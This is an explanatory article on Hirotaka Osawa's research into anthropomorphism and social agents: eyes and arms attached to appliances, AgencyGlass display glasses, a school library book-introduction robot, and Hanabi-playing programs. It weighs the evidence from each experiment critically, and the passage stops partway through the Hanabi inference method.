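# Hirotaka Osawa's research on anthropomorphism and social agents

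## Who is Hirotaka Osawa, and what does he mean by a social agent?

Hirotaka Osawa (大澤 博隆) is a Japanese engineer and professor at Keio University who works on human–agent interaction (HAI), the study and design of interaction between people and artificial systems that people take to be social beings, such as a talking robot, a character on a screen or a chatbot. Much of his work concerns anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as intention, feeling or attention to nonhuman things. He has attached eyes and arms to household appliances to see how people respond, and has worked on software for games in which a player must guess what a partner intends. He is not Masahiko Osawa of Nihon University, who works in the same field.

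### Career

Osawa took all three of his degrees at Keio and finished his doctorate in engineering in March 2009. He was a visiting researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from September 2009 to March 2010, and became an assistant professor at Keio in 2011. From October 2011 to March 2014 he worked on a project on anthropomorphic interfaces under PRESTO, a funding programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. He moved to the University of Tsukuba as an assistant professor in 2013 and returned to Keio as an associate professor in April 2022. He has been a full professor since April 2026, according to the profile in Keio University's long interview with him, *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026).

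### Tools and social agents

People expect a tool only to do its job, but when they watch a machine run by itself, they tend to anthropomorphize it and come to expect the kind of exchange they would have with another person. Osawa (2025) describes this response in *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society*, a statement of his laboratory's aims, and calls an artificial system that people treat this way a "social agent."

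In *AI cares Human*, on an undated laboratory page from his Tsukuba years, Osawa gives a tighter definition of an agent as an artificial social actor that users accept through their intentional stance, whether or not they are conscious of doing so. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. Suppose a printer stops halfway through a page. A user who thinks the printer wants more paper, rather than just checking whether the tray is empty, has taken the intentional stance. If that user also starts talking to the printer and half expects a response, the printer has become a social agent in Osawa's sense.

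Under this definition, whether something is a social agent depends on how the user responds to it. A printer needs no intelligence to qualify, and the same printer can be a tool for one person and a social agent for another. Because of the clause about consciousness, researchers can't rely only on asking people whether a printer has intentions. Someone can answer no and still respond to it socially, so researchers also have to observe what people do, such as where they look and whether they follow a request.

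In current talk of "AI agents", the word "agent" has a different meaning, based on what a system can do. The call for papers for the field's 2026 conference, which appears in ISPR's *Call* (2026), describes agency as the capacity to act proactively and make independent decisions in pursuit of complex goals. A program that reorders stock overnight, with nobody watching, may have considerable agency by this standard without being a social agent to anyone. A waste bin with eyes can be a social agent even though it does almost nothing. A chatbot that plans tasks and holds a conversation is an agent in both senses.

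Osawa wanted appliances to become agents for a practical reason. In his final report on the PRESTO project, *擬人化を利用した人間の認知機能補助インタフェースの開発* ("Development of an interface that uses anthropomorphism to support human cognitive functions"), he argues that everyday devices have acquired so many functions and such complicated internal states that users cannot understand them by analogy with single-purpose tools, so most of the functions go unused. But people already know how to follow a glance or listen to an explanation, and a device that uses these skills can help them understand how it works.

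One objection is that manufacturers could design clearer appliances. Osawa and his former teacher Michita Imai reply in their 2010 book chapter, *Interaction between a Human and an Anthropomorphized Object*, that improving the design of every object is too difficult. This is a reasonable point about the appliances already in people's homes, which nobody is going to redesign, but it is less persuasive for new ones.

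### The media equation and the honesty box

The same chapter draws on two earlier pieces of research for the idea that people respond socially to objects. One is the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's finding that people respond to computers and media much as they respond to people. Osawa and Imai cite Reeves and Nass's 1996 book for the idea that people can accept an object as a partner in communication and, under some circumstances, act as if it had a "virtual" body.

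The other is an experiment on a much smaller stimulus, a picture of a pair of eyes. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (*Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, 2006) ran it in a coffee room at the University of Newcastle, where 48 members of the psychology division could make tea or coffee and pay into an honesty box. The room's layout made it unlikely that anyone would see who failed to pay. A notice at eye height gave the prices, and for ten weeks the researchers changed its banner every week, alternating between eyes that looked straight at the reader and flowers. Each week they divided the money collected by the volume of milk consumed, their best available measure of how many drinks people had made.

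People paid an average of £0.417 per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes, 2.76 times the £0.151 they paid in the weeks with flowers. Payment per litre rose at every change from flowers to eyes and fell at every change back, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011). The pictures had no detectable effect on how much people drank. Bateson and colleagues thought it unlikely that the eyes had merely drawn more attention to the notice, because everyone already knew the rule about paying and nobody making a drink could miss the notice. They proposed instead that the eyes made people feel watched, perhaps automatically and unconsciously, and so made them concerned about their reputation.

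Osawa and Imai misreport this result. They write that participants "gazed 2.76 times more" at the eyes than at the flower, but the figure refers to money, and Bateson and colleagues did not measure gaze. A finding about gaze would be about attention, which is the explanation that Bateson and colleagues argued against. The actual result supports Osawa's general point better than his version does, because paying for a drink, unlike looking at a notice, costs something.

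Osawa and Imai also present the study as a demonstration of anthropomorphization, but that is their interpretation. Bateson and colleagues do not use the term, and their explanation does not require the coffee drinkers to have seen the notice itself as an agent. The drinkers may only have felt that some person could be looking. Osawa had to test for himself whether eyes fixed to a machine lead people to see the machine as an agent. The coffee-room result also rests on little data, ten weekly totals from one department, though Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, credit it with a significant impact on the social sciences.

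### The Robovie hug

Osawa recalls that, as a third-year undergraduate, he joined the laboratory where Imai taught and told Imai that he wanted to work on neural networks. Imai replied that AI is most interesting where people interact and unpredictable things happen, and where a designer has to think about how a machine should interpret them and respond. Osawa did not understand at the time what Imai meant.

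The laboratory had a robot named Robovie, built for communication research. When its sensors detected a person spreading their arms and asking for a hug, Robovie approached, said "I love you" and hugged them. In Keio University's *The Imagination of Keio Science and Technology* (2025), an interview about his research, Osawa recalls that he was deeply moved when he tried it, although he thought he understood the mechanism well enough. He says that realising some things cannot be understood without experiencing them may have been the origin of his work on HAI.

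This is one person's memory of an event about twenty years earlier, so it proves little about people in general. But it illustrates why his definition of an agent covers users who are unaware of their own stance. Osawa knew that sensors and a programmed routine produced the hug, and he had the feeling anyway. If other people are like him, explaining how a machine works will not be enough to change how users react to it.

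### Designing relationships

In a 2026 Keio University interview, Osawa says, "What I am doing is designing 'relationships'." While many researchers try to make robots and AI more capable, Osawa starts by asking how the person who hears the voice or sees the gesture perceives intelligence and reacts to it. For example, he says people understand the same spoken message from a machine better if they feel some familiarity with the machine. This example goes back to his early experiments with appliances that explained their own use, which won him an award while he was a master's student.

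This approach follows from the definition. If a machine becomes a social agent only when somebody takes it for one, a more powerful processor or a better algorithm makes no difference unless it changes something the person notices. A small change in what the person sees or hears may matter more.

Osawa also wants social agents to extend what a society can do. In his laboratory statement, he compares them with human augmentation, a field that tries to extend what individuals can do, for instance by helping them carry things they otherwise couldn't. He suggests that people might understand a subject better by teaching it to an agent or competing with one. He also says there that such systems could eventually guide and instruct users. Because they could also mislead users, trust is a concern from the start.

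Starting from the recipient makes success hard to measure. In a 2025 interview with Keio University, Osawa acknowledges that it is hard to set a standard for whether an agent is acceptable or human-like, and that ratings vary widely between individuals. He considers the work worth doing if it can save even one person in ten. That is a fair defence of a research programme or of a device that people choose for themselves, but it would be a poor argument for putting eyes on a machine that all ten have to use.

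### The field of human–agent interaction

HAI developed as a field in Japan, where researchers have held a symposium on it every year since 2006. The journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published a special issue on the subject in November 2006 (JSAI, *2006(Vol.21)Journal*). The first international conference took place in Sapporo on 7–9 August 2013. In the registration notice, *iHAI2013事前参加登録開始のお知らせ*, Katagami (2013) explains that the organisers planned it because separate research fields had studied robots and software agents, and few studies had looked at the various kinds of agent together. The conference was to cover how people interact with robots, with software, and with one another through agents. Osawa was the web chair and helped with the local organisation.

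The organisers asked reviewers to give more credit for impact and originality than for strict experimental evaluation, and they welcomed position papers and preliminary studies. Osawa had similar priorities. He writes in his PRESTO report that he concentrated more on new proposals and problems than on evaluation experiments, and one of the experiments in it had 16 participants. This approach suits a young field that needs ideas, but it leaves many findings supported by a single small trial.

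Seiji Yamada of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, one of the two general chairs in 2013, gives HAI a much narrower purpose than Osawa, who hopes to extend society through agents. Yamada (2021), in *HAIヒューマンエージェントインタラクション*, presents HAI as a new kind of engineering that removes the unease ordinary users feel when they first encounter AI, so that people and AI can work together.

The conference has since taken place in South Korea, Singapore, Germany, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden, among other places. In November 2025 it was held at Keio's Hiyoshi campus in Yokohama, with Osawa as a general chair. The organisers scheduled the 2026 conference for Osaka on 16–19 November, with the theme "From Interaction to Agency" and topics including trust, delegation and control in agentic AI systems.

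### Three lines of work

Osawa's own research is mainly on anthropomorphism, social intelligence and science fiction. He uses "social intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to others, which includes cooperating with them and sometimes betraying them. He began studying it at Tsukuba, after his first work on anthropomorphism, because he thought AI research needed it to go further.

Osawa studies science fiction partly to anticipate what will go wrong when agents enter everyday life, because he believes novelists have already explored many of these problems. He was president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan from 2022 to 2024 and has directed a science fiction research centre at Keio since January 2024. In one study, summarised in his online Keio University research record, *大澤 博隆*, he and his colleagues analysed 115 fictional AI systems and sorted them into human-like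 characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. He also promotes "SF prototyping", in which writers and companies imagine a future together and then work out how to get there from the present.

Anthropomorphism and social intelligence are the subject here. Anthropomorphism came first, in the experiments with household appliances.

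## What makes people treat an appliance or a box as someone?

Osawa first approached this question by giving machines body parts. With Imai and other colleagues at Keio, he built a kit of eyes and arms that fastens to an ordinary object with Velcro. He called it a "display robot" because it presents information. The method, direct anthropomorphization, makes the object itself the agent, so no separate robot or on-screen character speaks for it.

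### Eyes, arms and a virtual body

In the version in Osawa and Imai's 2010 chapter, each eye is a small, 180-gram LCD panel. Each arm is 25 centimetres long, with six small motors hidden under cloth and a glove. The arms can gesture and point but cannot lift anything, since the appliance already performs its own task.

Human eyes show other people what their owner is looking at, and the panels imitate only this function. The software treats each panel as a window in front of an imaginary eyeball. It takes the position of the target, draws a straight line from there to the centre of the eyeball, and puts the iris where the line crosses the panel. If x is the target, c the centre of the eyeball, q any point on the panel and a the direction at right angles to the panel, the iris belongs at

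p = c + t(x − c), where t = a·(q − c) / a·(x − c).

If the centre of the eyeball lies 5 centimetres behind the middle of the panel, and a cup stands one metre in front of the panel and half a metre to the right, the iris appears about 2.4 centimetres to the right of the middle. The software repeats the calculation for the other eye. It uses position sensors on the two panels to work out which way the pair is facing. The panels must stand upright at a known angle to each other.

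The eyes and arms also suggest where the rest of the body is. Osawa calls this imagined body the virtual body image. If a washing machine has eyes, people can take its door for a mouth, and a recorded voice can ask them to throw the clothes "in my mouth" instead of "through the door". In an early project, Osawa wrote software that used the positions of the eyes and arms to decide which parts of an object were its head and stomach. The software could then turn a command to push a point at certain coordinates into a spoken request to push the machine's tummy.

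Such phrases also deal with an ambiguity in spoken instructions. When a voice in a room full of devices says to press the button on the right, the listener may not know which device is meant, or whether "right" is the device's or their own. Eyes and arms show which device is speaking and give it a point of view.

### The refrigerator and the desk

In *Anthropomorphized object using displaying robot*, Osawa, Mukai and Imai (2006) tested whether eyes change what people do. They put 21 students, one at a time, in a classroom with a refrigerator and nine objects, and told them only that there was a device in front of them and that they would hear something. For 11 students, chosen at random, the refrigerator had eyes on its door. The eyes turned to the student and then to an object, and a voice said "I want that." For the other ten, a speaker behind the refrigerator gave the object's location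 instead, as in "I want the one on the washstand." At the end, the voice asked everyone to "put it in my tummy."

All 11 students who saw the eyes responded by putting something into the refrigerator or, if they had already done so, by actions such as opening and closing its door. Only six of the ten who heard the voice alone responded in these ways, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). The other four never touched the objects, although they looked at the places the voice named. They apparently understood where the objects were but not who wanted them. One of the four held an object against their own stomach.

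This is good evidence that the two set-ups had different effects, but it depends on four people. If one of the 11 had ignored the request, the p-value would have been about 0.15. The wording also differed between the groups, and no group saw an attachment that moved but did not look human, such as a swivelling lamp. The eyes may have helped because they looked like eyes, or because they showed where the voice was coming from.

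The eyes also pointed imprecisely. When they turned to a small persimmon with other objects close by, five of the 11 students picked up the wrong thing. In a second test, ten students marked where they thought the eyes were looking. Their guesses were widely scattered, though the students could tell left from right.

The position of the eyes also seems to matter. In the 2010 chapter, Osawa and Imai describe tests with three refrigerators, one with eyes at the top, one with eyes at the bottom and one with only a voice. They conclude that eyes at the top made people see the upper part as a head and strengthened the idea of a stomach below it. Osawa, Mukai and Imai (2007), in *Anthropomorphization Framework for Human-Object Communication*, also report that the place of attachment affects the body people imagine. The chapter gives no figures comparing eyes at the top with eyes at the bottom,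 so its claim is harder to assess than the comparison between eyes and voice.

Some objects need fewer added human features than others before people treat them as someone. Osawa, Mukai and Imai (2007), in *Shadow of the Body generated by Human's Body Parts*, placed a box on a desk and attached eyes and arms to the desk for one group of students, to the box for another and to neither for a third. A voice then gave instructions such as to put some black tape "in the tummy", without saying whose. Most students put the tape in the box when it had the eyes and arms, and so did most of those who saw no body parts. These two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.211). When the desk had the eyes and arms, most students put the tape in the desk, and this group differed significantly from both others (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.001).

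So people were already inclined to treat the box as the speaker, and adding body parts made little difference. They were not inclined to treat the desk that way until it had eyes and arms. The paper reports its participants inconsistently, giving a total of 25 but three groups of ten. Even so, the result is a reason not to put eyes on everything, because a voice may be enough for an object with an obvious inside and outside.

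### A talking printer and a robot beside a printer

Osawa objects to putting a talking robot next to an unmodified appliance because the robot becomes one more thing to look at. In *Evaluation of Anthropomorphized Object for Human Object Interaction*, Osawa and Imai (2008) cite a trial by Murakawa and Totoki in which a shop robot stopped customers and drew their attention to product information, but sales did not rise. They also cite Fukayama and colleagues, who found that a human-like character in the middle of a screen tended to impair people's memory of the information.

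They tested the objection on 29 visitors to a laboratory exhibition at a university festival. A laser printer with eyes and arms explained nine things about itself to 16 of them, such as where the power button was and how to clear a paper jam, and called itself "I". Robovie, the robot whose hug had impressed Osawa as a student, gave the other 13 the same explanation but said "the printer" instead of "I". The recordings were otherwise the same, and visitors in both groups sometimes had to operate the printer. Afterwards, the visitors wrote down everything they could remember about the printer's functions.

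Visitors recalled an average of 2.3 functions after the printer's explanation and 1.3 after Robovie's (p = 0.029). Eye tracking produced usable data for 11 people in each group. Those with the talking printer looked at it 85 percent of the time, while those with Robovie looked at the printer 42 percent of the time. Eight of the 11 in the Robovie group looked at the robot longer than at the printer, and some only glanced at the printer when the robot pointed to it.

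The gaze result is less informative than it seems because people tend to look at whoever is talking, and in one group the printer was the speaker. Recall is the better test because the set-up did not guarantee that looking at the printer would help people remember what they heard. However, Osawa and Imai ran the two conditions on different days, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also had no group that heard the explanation from a plain printer. The experiment supports the case against a second agent, but it does not show that people learn more from a printer with eyes and arms than from one with only a voice.

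In *Evaluation of Function Explaining from Artifacts using a Direct Anthropomorphization Method*, Osawa, Ohmura and Imai (2008) report the same advantage over Robovie in attention and memory.

### The trash box and the exercise bike

Most participants in these early laboratory experiments were male university students. To find out who else would accept such objects, Osawa and Imai set up a booth at a university laboratory and attached the display robot to a small trash box on one day and an exercise bike on the next. When a camera detected a face, the eyes turned towards it. If the person stayed for four seconds, a voice called "Hello!", "Welcome!", "Hey!" or "Yeah!" and an arm beckoned.

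Osawa and Imai received 52 valid replies to a voluntary questionnaire that asked people to rate what they had seen using 17 pairs of adjectives, such as hot or cold and wise or foolish. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales in a large set of ratings. They named the strongest scale "sociability", and it accounted for 28.8 percent of the variation. High scores went with ratings such as hot, flexible, fast, showy and wise. The mean score was 0.434 for the 16 women and −0.378 for the 31 men. Five people did not state their sex.

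They concluded that women had a more favourable impression of the display robot than men did. They suggested that women saw the object and its attachments as one character, while men saw separate devices and noticed their faults. As evidence, they cited written comments and said that some women were surprised to learn that the parts were separate from the object.

The gap is probably not a fluke, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 0.8 between groups of this size if the scores have the usual standard deviation of one. Its cause is unclear, though. Replying was voluntary, so the women who replied may have been unusually keen, or the men unusually critical. Nobody rated a plain trash box or a plain exercise bike for comparison, so the women may have liked the eyes and arms more, or they may have given warmer ratings to whatever the laboratory showed them. The name "sociability"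 also overstates what the scale measures, since being fast and showy counts towards the score. The scale doesn't measure whether people would accept the object in their kitchen.

The claim about age is weaker. Osawa and Imai write that everyone accepted the display robot except people aged 10 to 19, who they thought found it embarrassing. But only 46 people gave their age, an average of fewer than eight for each of the six age groups. In his account of the earlier development project, Osawa also includes people in their twenties among those with a less favourable impression. Children under ten pulled the robot's arms and pushed its eyes, while older children and students watched from a distance. The older ones may have been embarrassed, or just wary of breaking a laboratory's equipment.

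In *Self-introducing interface for helping user's learning*, a report on a project that ran from 2013 to 2016, Osawa (2017) still lists it as known that children over ten do not much like anthropomorphic expression, and says only that the cause is unclear. The 52 replies alone cannot establish that dislike. The same project found that younger adults judged a device's human-likeness separately from its usability, while older adults did not. Osawa infers that anthropomorphism can improve or worsen an older person's opinion of a device, which would mean that badly chosen eyes could put an older user off a good appliance.

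The complaints in the booth study may be more useful to a designer than the averages. Some people found the gaze inaccurate or frightening, and others did not know what the object wanted from them. Osawa and Imai concluded that the invitation failed because a trash box has no obvious reason to invite people over. They recommended giving the object an intention that suits its function, so that a trash box asks for rubbish and an exercise bike asks people to exercise.

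### Separating the cues

This work had mostly used eyes, arms, a voice and a first-person script together. In the PRESTO project of 2011 to 2014, Osawa tried to separate them. He argued that earlier researchers had not treated anthropomorphism as divisible, and he wanted to identify the individual cues so that designers could add only those a device needed. He studied shape, movement and the user's experience, and used repeated games to study timing.

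The work on shape used a robot with a head and two arms. In *Researching Nonverbal Communication Strategies in Human-Robot Interaction*, Osawa and Imai (2013) divided 36 people into 18 pairs. One member of each pair stood in another room, watched the scene on video, and controlled the robot with their head and hands through motion capture. The other sat in front of the robot and had to assemble a building from wooden blocks by following its gestures. Neither could speak. The robot's head could move for nine pairs, and the researchers switched off its neck for the other nine. They recorded the pairs after letting them practise until they could no longer improve.

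When the robot's head could move, the pairs took turns. The builder pointed to a block, the robot nodded or shook its head, and the builder went on. When the neck was fixed, the robot's arms kept moving while the builder carried the block, and the builder watched and followed. The robot moved for 76 percent of the time that builders spent lifting blocks, compared with 61 percent when the head could move (p = 0.004). The ratio of confirmation before lifting a block fell from 0.63 to 0.09, and the average time to handle a block rose from 7.7 to 12.8 seconds.

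In his PRESTO report, Osawa describes this as a shift from human-led to robot-led conversation. He suggests that people stop assuming a robot with a fixed neck has the same abilities they do, and so adapt to it. In the 2013 paper, he and Imai give a more mechanical explanation, which is that a robot without a working neck has fewer ways to say yes or no, and this forced the pairs into another style. That explanation doesn't require the builder to think of the robot differently. Osawa and Imai suggest that a robot-led style may be the best one for such a robot, but the slower handling is a reason to doubt this. They also warn that the result does not directly apply to robots that talk.

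A second experiment removed nearly everything that looked human. In *Examination of Communication Model using Only Two-axis Actuators*, Osawa, Kuwayama and colleagues (2011) used an open box that could only tilt and turn. First, two people steered it with a joystick while eight others, who didn't know what would happen, responded to it. People came to read up-and-down movement as a nod and side-to-side movement as a refusal. Because the box was symmetrical, they also used its movements to tell which side was the front.

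The researchers then programmed the box to behave in a similar way by itself:

1. It turned its front to the person and nodded until the person had watched it for five seconds.
2. It turned its front to an object and then its opening to the person, and repeated this until the person approached the object.
3. If the person took the wrong object, it shook from side to side. If the person took the right one, it presented its opening and kept still until the object was inside.

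Ten graduate students, told only to go in, entered a room containing the box and three objects. Seven picked up the correct object first, and by the end eight had put only that object in the box. Random choice would produce seven or more correct first picks only about 2 percent of the time. Among the failures, one student took the shaking for joy. Another held up two objects in turn, apparently expecting the box to compare them and choose. The box could not do this, but its very simple movements had led the student to overestimate its intelligence.

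Tobita, Osawa and colleagues (2012), in *Examination of the possibility of the non-language Turing test with the robot*, tested whether people could tell a trash box's automatic movements from those controlled by a human operator. Fifteen people each made three guesses and got an average of 1.4 right, which is close to chance. Three people who mistook the program for a person said that its movements wobbled or wasted effort. The test was small and could have missed a modest ability to tell the difference, but it suggests that a little irregularity makes a machine seem more human.

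Turning seems to be important. In preliminary tests for the box, Osawa found that rotation could guide people's behaviour, but sliding back and forth or sideways was not enough on its own. This may be because people first need to find a front, and an object that turns to face them shows where its attention is supposed to be.

Operating an agent can also change how people respond to it. In another PRESTO experiment, some participants operated an agent before interacting with it, while others did not. Those who had operated the fixed-neck version rated the interaction as more accurate and more natural, but operating the human-like version made no difference to later ratings. Osawa interprets this as empathy, in which people project themselves into the agent's position and become more ready to anthropomorphize it. Participants may also just have learned what the gestures meant. That would explain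 why practice made no difference with the human-like robot, whose nods needed no learning.

Osawa built several applications from these findings. MorphingAgency is a set of attachable eyes and hands that change shape to make a device seem more or less like an agent. In a trial with 16 people, the sense of an agent's presence was strongest with both eyes and hands, weaker with eyes alone, weaker still with hands alone, and weakest with neither. In a preliminary test of a related system, an explanation about heating food moved from a refrigerator to a microwave oven, and users understood that both machines presented the same agent.

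BReA (Blended Reality Agent) made a character seem to leave a screen and enter the room. As the character "moved out", physical parts attached to the display changed shape to continue its body. Osawa tried it as a sales assistant in a campus shop with 58 users, who turned in the direction it indicated and moved their bodies along with events on the screen. He writes that on-screen characters had been thought unlikely to draw such responses, but his PRESTO report gives no results for a screen-only version in the same shop. The later project did make a comparison, using a printer. According to Osawa, people changed the toner faster, and talked more while doing so, when the agent giving the explanation extended from the screen into the real world.

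A more vivid agent does not always change behaviour. In *EVALUATION OF BEHAVIOR INDUCTION BY ANTHROPOMORPHIZING THE BODY PART*, Saito and Osawa (2018) projected a face onto the back of participants' hands while the participants moved an object, hoping to make them treat the hand more carefully. They also projected a meter and a bomb for comparison. The face improved participants' impressions of their hand but did not make them take more care of it, so a questionnaire alone would have made the face look successful.

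In the self-assessment at the end of his PRESTO report, Osawa says he could not evaluate every condition that prompts anthropomorphism, but believed he had assessed how combinations of shape, movement and timing affect people. The programme's reviewer praised his attempt to divide anthropomorphism into parts and hoped he would next organise the many separate results into a system. That system would have to explain why a desk needs eyes to be treated as someone but a box does not, and why a face on a hand changes how people feel about it but not what they do.

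## What can a social agent do between people, and can it read their intentions?

After putting artificial eyes on appliances, Osawa designed a pair for people to wear. In Keio University's 2025 interview, he recalls wondering whether anthropomorphizing humans themselves could give them psychological support. The result was AgencyGlass, a pair of glasses with a small screen over each eye. The screens hide the wearer's eyes and show moving ones to the person opposite.

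### AgencyGlass

Motion sensors in one arm of the glasses detect the wearer's head movements, and a separate camera monitors people nearby. According to Kelion's (2014) BBC News report, *Cyborg glasses save users the need to control emotions*, the displayed eyes blink when the wearer nods and blink several times when the wearer shakes their head. If the software detects someone looking straight at the wearer, the eyes turn to look back. The wearer chooses an emotion beforehand, such as "attentive". According to an AFP story in Business Recorder, the prototype weighed about 100 grams, ran for roughly an hour on its battery and cost just over 30,000 yen to make.

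Osawa wanted the glasses to relieve emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing the feelings one shows to others. A flight attendant, for example, has to keep smiling at a passenger who complains. Osawa told AFP that the gap between displayed and true feelings makes some workers ill. Robots already help with physical labour and computers with mental work, and he thought a device could help with emotional labour too.

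Sources give different dates for the device. According to the 2025 interview, Osawa announced it in 2017, but he already describes it in the report on his PRESTO project, which ended in March 2014. *Emotional Cyborg*, a conference abstract from the same month, also describes it. The later date probably refers to a version for blind people, which Goto, Wang and Osawa presented in 2017 in *Development and evaluation of wearable device to support communication by gaze*. If the person opposite turns to one side, these glasses vibrate on that side and the displayed eyes turn the same way. Once the wearer's head has turned to match, the eyes return to the middle.

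An earlier test, reported in *Effect of Substitution Device of Emotional Labor on Task Processing Time*, compared the glasses with human eyes. In 2016, Goto and Osawa asked ten students to do sums such as "the blue number on board A plus the red number on board B". The experimenter looked at the student, looked towards the board or followed the student's gaze, each with and without the glasses.

When the gaze was meant to indicate the board, students found the task harder with the glasses and reported more negative feelings. They also took about 0.4 seconds longer to answer, although this difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Goto and Osawa suggest that the eyes looked out of place on the face. Another problem was that the eyes could only look left, right, up or down, while the boards stood at an angle.

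Students' workload and mood did not differ significantly between glasses that followed their gaze and human eyes. Goto and Osawa concluded that the glasses could share attention as a person does. A test with ten students is too small to support that conclusion because it could easily miss a difference. The displayed eyes also reacted about a second late, and some students complained about the delay.

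### Eye contact for blind people

Blind people were a promising group of users because many wanted help with eye contact. Goto and colleagues cite a survey of 20 visually impaired people. Seventeen liked the idea of a device that would tell them where the other person was looking, and 14 liked the idea of glasses that would return eye contact automatically.

The largest tests used a related device developed at Eindhoven University of Technology. Shi Qiu, a doctoral student there, started from a prototype of AgencyGlass, and Osawa advised on the work. *Social Glasses* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which Osawa co-wrote, reports a test with 40 people who talked in pairs. It compared four conditions: no displayed gaze, a constant gaze, a random gaze, and an interactive gaze that responded to the partner. The interactive gaze improved the quality of communication, and the participants' comments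 agreed with the ratings. The random gaze was an important control because it tested whether any moving eyes would produce the same benefit.

A second experiment added a wristband that vibrated when the sighted partner looked at the glasses. *An evaluation of a wearable assistive device for augmenting social interactions* (2020) reports significant benefits from both the displayed gaze and the vibration. This experiment also had 40 participants, but only ten of the 20 pairs included a blind person. In the other ten, a sighted person wore a blindfold.

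The 2017 pilot by Goto and colleagues had only two participants, both sighted. One felt anxious without sight and found the vibrations reassuring, while the other felt more at ease when he could not sense anyone looking at him. Someone used to being blind may react differently from someone who has just put on a blindfold.

The evidence for vibration is also mixed. Qiu's doctoral thesis (2019), also titled *Social Glasses*, describes an earlier test of vibration alone with 30 people. The vibration had no significant effect on how engaged they felt in the conversation.

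### Attention the wearer may not be paying

An obvious objection to AgencyGlass is that it can make wearers look attentive when they are not. Osawa joked about this in a promotional video, where he seems alert at a meeting while asleep behind the screens. According to The Daily Dot, he replies that this is not exactly deception because people can see the glasses. He adds that the glasses' "emotional support reduces a user's cognitive load for social manners."

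The reply is only partly convincing. A passenger who sees the glasses knows that the eyes are artificial, but still can't tell whether the flight attendant is listening, which people normally judge by eye contact. The reply would also become less convincing as the device improved, because Goto and Osawa proposed hiding the wiring and changing the white frame to a colour such as black to make it look more like ordinary glasses. And people may respond to the eyes even when they know they are artificial, as Osawa did to the Robovie hug.

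The objection is weaker when the wearer is blind. A blind person may be listening closely but unable to show it with their eyes, and the glasses can show that attention for them. The glasses would still return a look if the wearer had stopped listening, but the vibration at least tells the wearer that someone is looking. KAKEN's *2016 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, a record in Japan's database of research grants, lists how much automation of this kind people will accept as one of the project's open questions.

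### The book-introduction robot

AgencyGlass acts for one person in a conversation, whereas Osawa's book-introduction robot passed messages among the children of a whole school. *Social agents as catalysts* (Osawa, Horino and Sato, 2022) describes a trial of the robot in the library of Imakashima Elementary School in Tsukuba. The trial lasted 490 days, from June 2019 to October 2020, and the robot operated on 288 of them.

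A child typed an introduction to a book, designed a face for the robot and inserted commands for its expressions and movements. The robot then performed the introduction to other children, who could press a button if they liked it. The software showed the child who wrote it how many times others had played it.

The children made 76 introductions. Those with longer texts tended to get more approval, perhaps because they explained the books better. Many began and ended with a command that tipped the robot forward. The button for this command showed only an arrow, so the children had worked out for themselves that the movement could serve as a bow.

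The children also helped one another. Older pupils sat with younger ones and pointed out what to do on the screen, and groups discussed which command should come last. Some children asked to learn how to repair the robot. Others visited classrooms to advertise it and surveyed the whole school to choose its name.

Osawa calls a robot like this a catalytic agent because its value lies in what its presence makes people do with one another. He therefore thinks it need not be smarter than a person, and that "a bit more clumsy than a human is just right." In Keio University's 2026 interview, he explains that a robot whose actions people can intervene in brings out their wish to help or teach. He is also developing a system in which children learn by teaching an agent. Based on his survey of fictional AIs, he sees potential for new agents in the "buddy" and infrastructure types.

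The trial shows that children will keep using such a system for over a year and will help one another with it. It had no comparison group, such as a school with the same software but no robot, so we can't tell whether the children helped one another more than they would have with a shared computer or a noticeboard for book reviews. In the 2026 interview, Osawa's robot is credited with interesting children who were not fond of books, but the 2022 paper does not measure interest in reading.

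Osawa and colleagues compare the trial with an earlier run, in which children stopped adding introductions after 54 days of operation. In the last two months of the new trial, children used the robot more than ten times a week and added about two introductions a week. But in between, on the 233rd day of operation, the researchers held a workshop for eight interested children and supplied a detailed manual, because some children had been giving up quickly and others were using the computer for videos and games. The offers to visit classes, name the robot and repair it came from that workshop, so the adults may have been as much of a catalyst as the robot.

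The trial did not test clumsiness either, because the researchers never compared a more capable robot with a less capable one. The system broke down once or twice a day. The breakdowns may have prompted some children to ask about repairs, but Osawa and colleagues suspect that they discouraged others. A robot that needs help with a task might bring children together, unlike one that will not start.

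### How a program reads a hint in Hanabi

The book robot did not need to understand the children because they wrote its words. Osawa's work on social intelligence, by contrast, concerns programs that have to work out what a partner means. Osawa uses the card game Hanabi to study theory of mind, the ability to infer what another person knows, wants or intends.

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, with numbers from 1 to 5. The players try to build a pile in each colour in ascending order, and they score a point for every card they place correctly, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out the matching cards in another player's hand. Each hint uses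 one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one.

Since hints are scarce, a player can learn something from the partner's choice of hint as well as from its literal content. Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and the other piles are empty. The partner tells the agent that its leftmost card is a 3, which could be any of five colours. The agent can narrow this down as follows:

1. It supposes that the card is a blue 3 and works out what the partner would then see.
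2. It applies its own rules to the partner's position. Nobody can play a blue 3 yet, and the team will need it later, so the rules give no particular reason to mention it.
3. It supposes instead that the card is a red 3. The team can play that card now, and the rules favour telling a partner about a playable card.
4. Only the red 3 gives the partner a good reason for the hint, so the agent concludes that it probably holds a red 3.

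The actual program compares many possible hands and counts how often each card appears in the hands that fit the partner's action. It accepts the most common card only if it appears at least 1.8 times as often as the next. For example, if 60 of the remaining hands had a red 3 in that position and 30 had a blue 3, the program would accept the red 3, but it would not if the counts were 50 and 30.

The program can also learn from a hint that its partner does not give. Suppose one of the program's cards is known to be green, and the green pile stands at 1. A partner with a token would probably point out that card if it were a 2. If the partner discards a card instead, the program's card is probably not a 2.

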